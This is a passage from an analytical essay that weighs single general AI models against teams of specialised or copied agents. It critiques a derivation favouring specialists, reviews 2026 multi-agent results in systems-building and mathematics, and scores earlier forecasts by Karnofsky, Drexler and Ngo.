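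The experiment is strong evidence against this team and weaker evidence against teams in general. It fits the argument about splitting, because nobody can divide a job before the customer has explained the problem. Many month-long professional projects also have clients who change their minds.

### A derivation that favours specialists

*Position*, the paper from May that favours systems of cooperating agents, derives an advantage for them mathematically. It supposes that real-world tasks fall into *K* separate groups, with one agent trained on each group and a router that sends every problem to the right agent. A problem in any one group varies in at most *d* ways, while the space that contains all the groups has *D* dimensions, a much larger number. With *N* training examples, and leaving out constants, the errors are roughly

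*N*^(−1/*D*) for a single model and *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*) for the agents.

Suppose there are ten groups, *d* is 5 and *D* is 20. With a million examples, the single model's error is 0.50 and the agents' is 0.63. With a billion, the single model's error is 0.35 and the agents' is 0.16. The agents' error falls below the single model's at about five million examples, and their advantage keeps growing after that.

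The single model does badly here because the derivation assumes it must learn across all *D* dimensions, as if it couldn't detect that the problems fall into groups. If it could, *d* would replace *D* in its formula, and the agents would have *K* times its error. The agents' advantage therefore depends on assuming that a large network can't find structure in its data, which large networks are good at doing.

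The derivation also gives each agent only its own share of the examples, so nothing one agent learns about English or arithmetic helps another. *Position* goes further when estimating how much worse the results are if a problem is sent to the wrong agent, and assumes that different groups of tasks share no useful features. Ngo's point about shared faculties is the opposite assumption, and the success of general models in translation, code and mathematics supports it.

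*Position* says that a system can have too few agents as well as too many, because specialisation reduces error until routing mistakes outweigh the gain. But the specialisation term in its formula is proportional to *K*/*N*^(1/*d*), which rises with the number of agents unless a finer division also lowers *d*. The formula as written therefore gives the smallest total error with one agent.

*Position* also argues that a single model has to compromise between tasks. If a setting works best at 0 for one task and at 2 for another, a model with only that setting might end up at 1 and do both tasks badly. A larger network can avoid the compromise by recognising the task and processing it differently. *Position* accepts that mixture-of-experts models benefit from this kind of routing, and developers train those models as one network. Its mathematics therefore supports divisions inside a model more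 than it supports separately trained agents.

### What developers run in late 2026

Leading developers now sell a few general models, which customers turn into services by describing a task. The same model can answer a question in seconds, work alone for hours or run as a team of copies. Developers also sell smaller models for simpler work. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, came in three sizes, and Yang and Shi used the two smaller ones in their customer-service experiment.

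Some of the longest projects use teams of agents. In May, Google (2026) described how its agents had built an operating system that could run FreeDoom, a free shooting game. The agents wrote everything from the memory management to the keyboard driver. In August, Google (2026) announced that teams of agents had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The agents could criticise and revise each other's work for hours or days. These teams ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's faster, cheaper models, so a team can achieve a lot without the company's most powerful model.

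Google DeepMind's number theory results of 2 December are a more recent example. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a system called Cogentic coordinated several agents, using an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work and also used a separate mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. They proved one of the Cohen–Lenstra predictions about the statistics of class groups. A class group measures how far a number system departs from the rule that every number factors into primes in only one way.

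On the four questions about architecture, Cogentic looks much like the team that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. It relied mainly on one general model, ran many agents, had a bounded goal and belonged to one company. People still choose the goals in this kind of work. VentureBeat's review of November's results, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), notes that human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

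These successes are compatible with the experiments in which teams did badly. Proofs are unusually easy to split into parts, and an operating system has standard components, so both suit a team. Google also had good reason to publicise projects that worked. The examples show that teams of copies can do very difficult work, but they can't show whether a single agent with the same number of tokens and more time would have done as well.

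### Scoring the old forecasts

Karnofsky, Drexler and Ngo gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate Brier scores for their forecasts. They were also describing AI more capable than any built so far. The table therefore only compares their expectations with the leading systems to date.

| Question | Leading systems, late 2026 | Karnofsky (2012) | Drexler (2019) | Ngo (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
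| One trained model or many? | Usually one general model, sometimes with smaller ones | No forecast | Many: mostly wrong | One: mostly right |
| One running unit or many? | Both, with teams on some long projects | No forecast | Many: partly right | One: partly right |
| Open-ended or bounded goals? | Mostly bounded | Bounded: right so far | Bounded: right so far | Open-ended: too early to say |
| One party in control or several? | Usually one for each system, several across the market | No forecast | Several across the market: right so far | No clear forecast |

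Karnofsky's main forecast, that AI would advise and people would act, doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. Many people use AI only for advice, but the leading models now also run commands and change files without asking about each step. Gwern was right about the direction of change. Karnofsky did better on goals, since current systems mostly work on tasks someone has given them.

Reassessing his forecast in 2023, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could provide many different services. He still thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, though at that level of abstraction it no longer forecasts how many AI models developers will train. He also wrote that people would probably build general agents even though services made them less valuable, and developers have since moved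 in that direction.

Ngo was right that shared abilities would favour one model. Ngo also suggested that services might arise because deep learning could replace people in many jobs without learning to reason in general ways, much as a system could imitate lawyers by studying court documents without understanding the law. That suggestion has held up less well, because models that prove open conjectures don't fit it.

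Ngo forecast that the first superhuman general AI would have open-ended goals. The mathematical systems of 2026 had bounded goals, but they are evidence against this forecast only if they can also do nearly everything else.

The results for the other rows depend partly on definitions. A thousand copies with one lead agent count as many running units, so Drexler gets some credit, although he expected different services rather than copies. If the copies act together as one agent, Ngo gets the credit instead. Goals are ambiguous in customer service because each conversation ends but the job continues indefinitely. Control is also unclear when one firm runs its agents on another firm's model.
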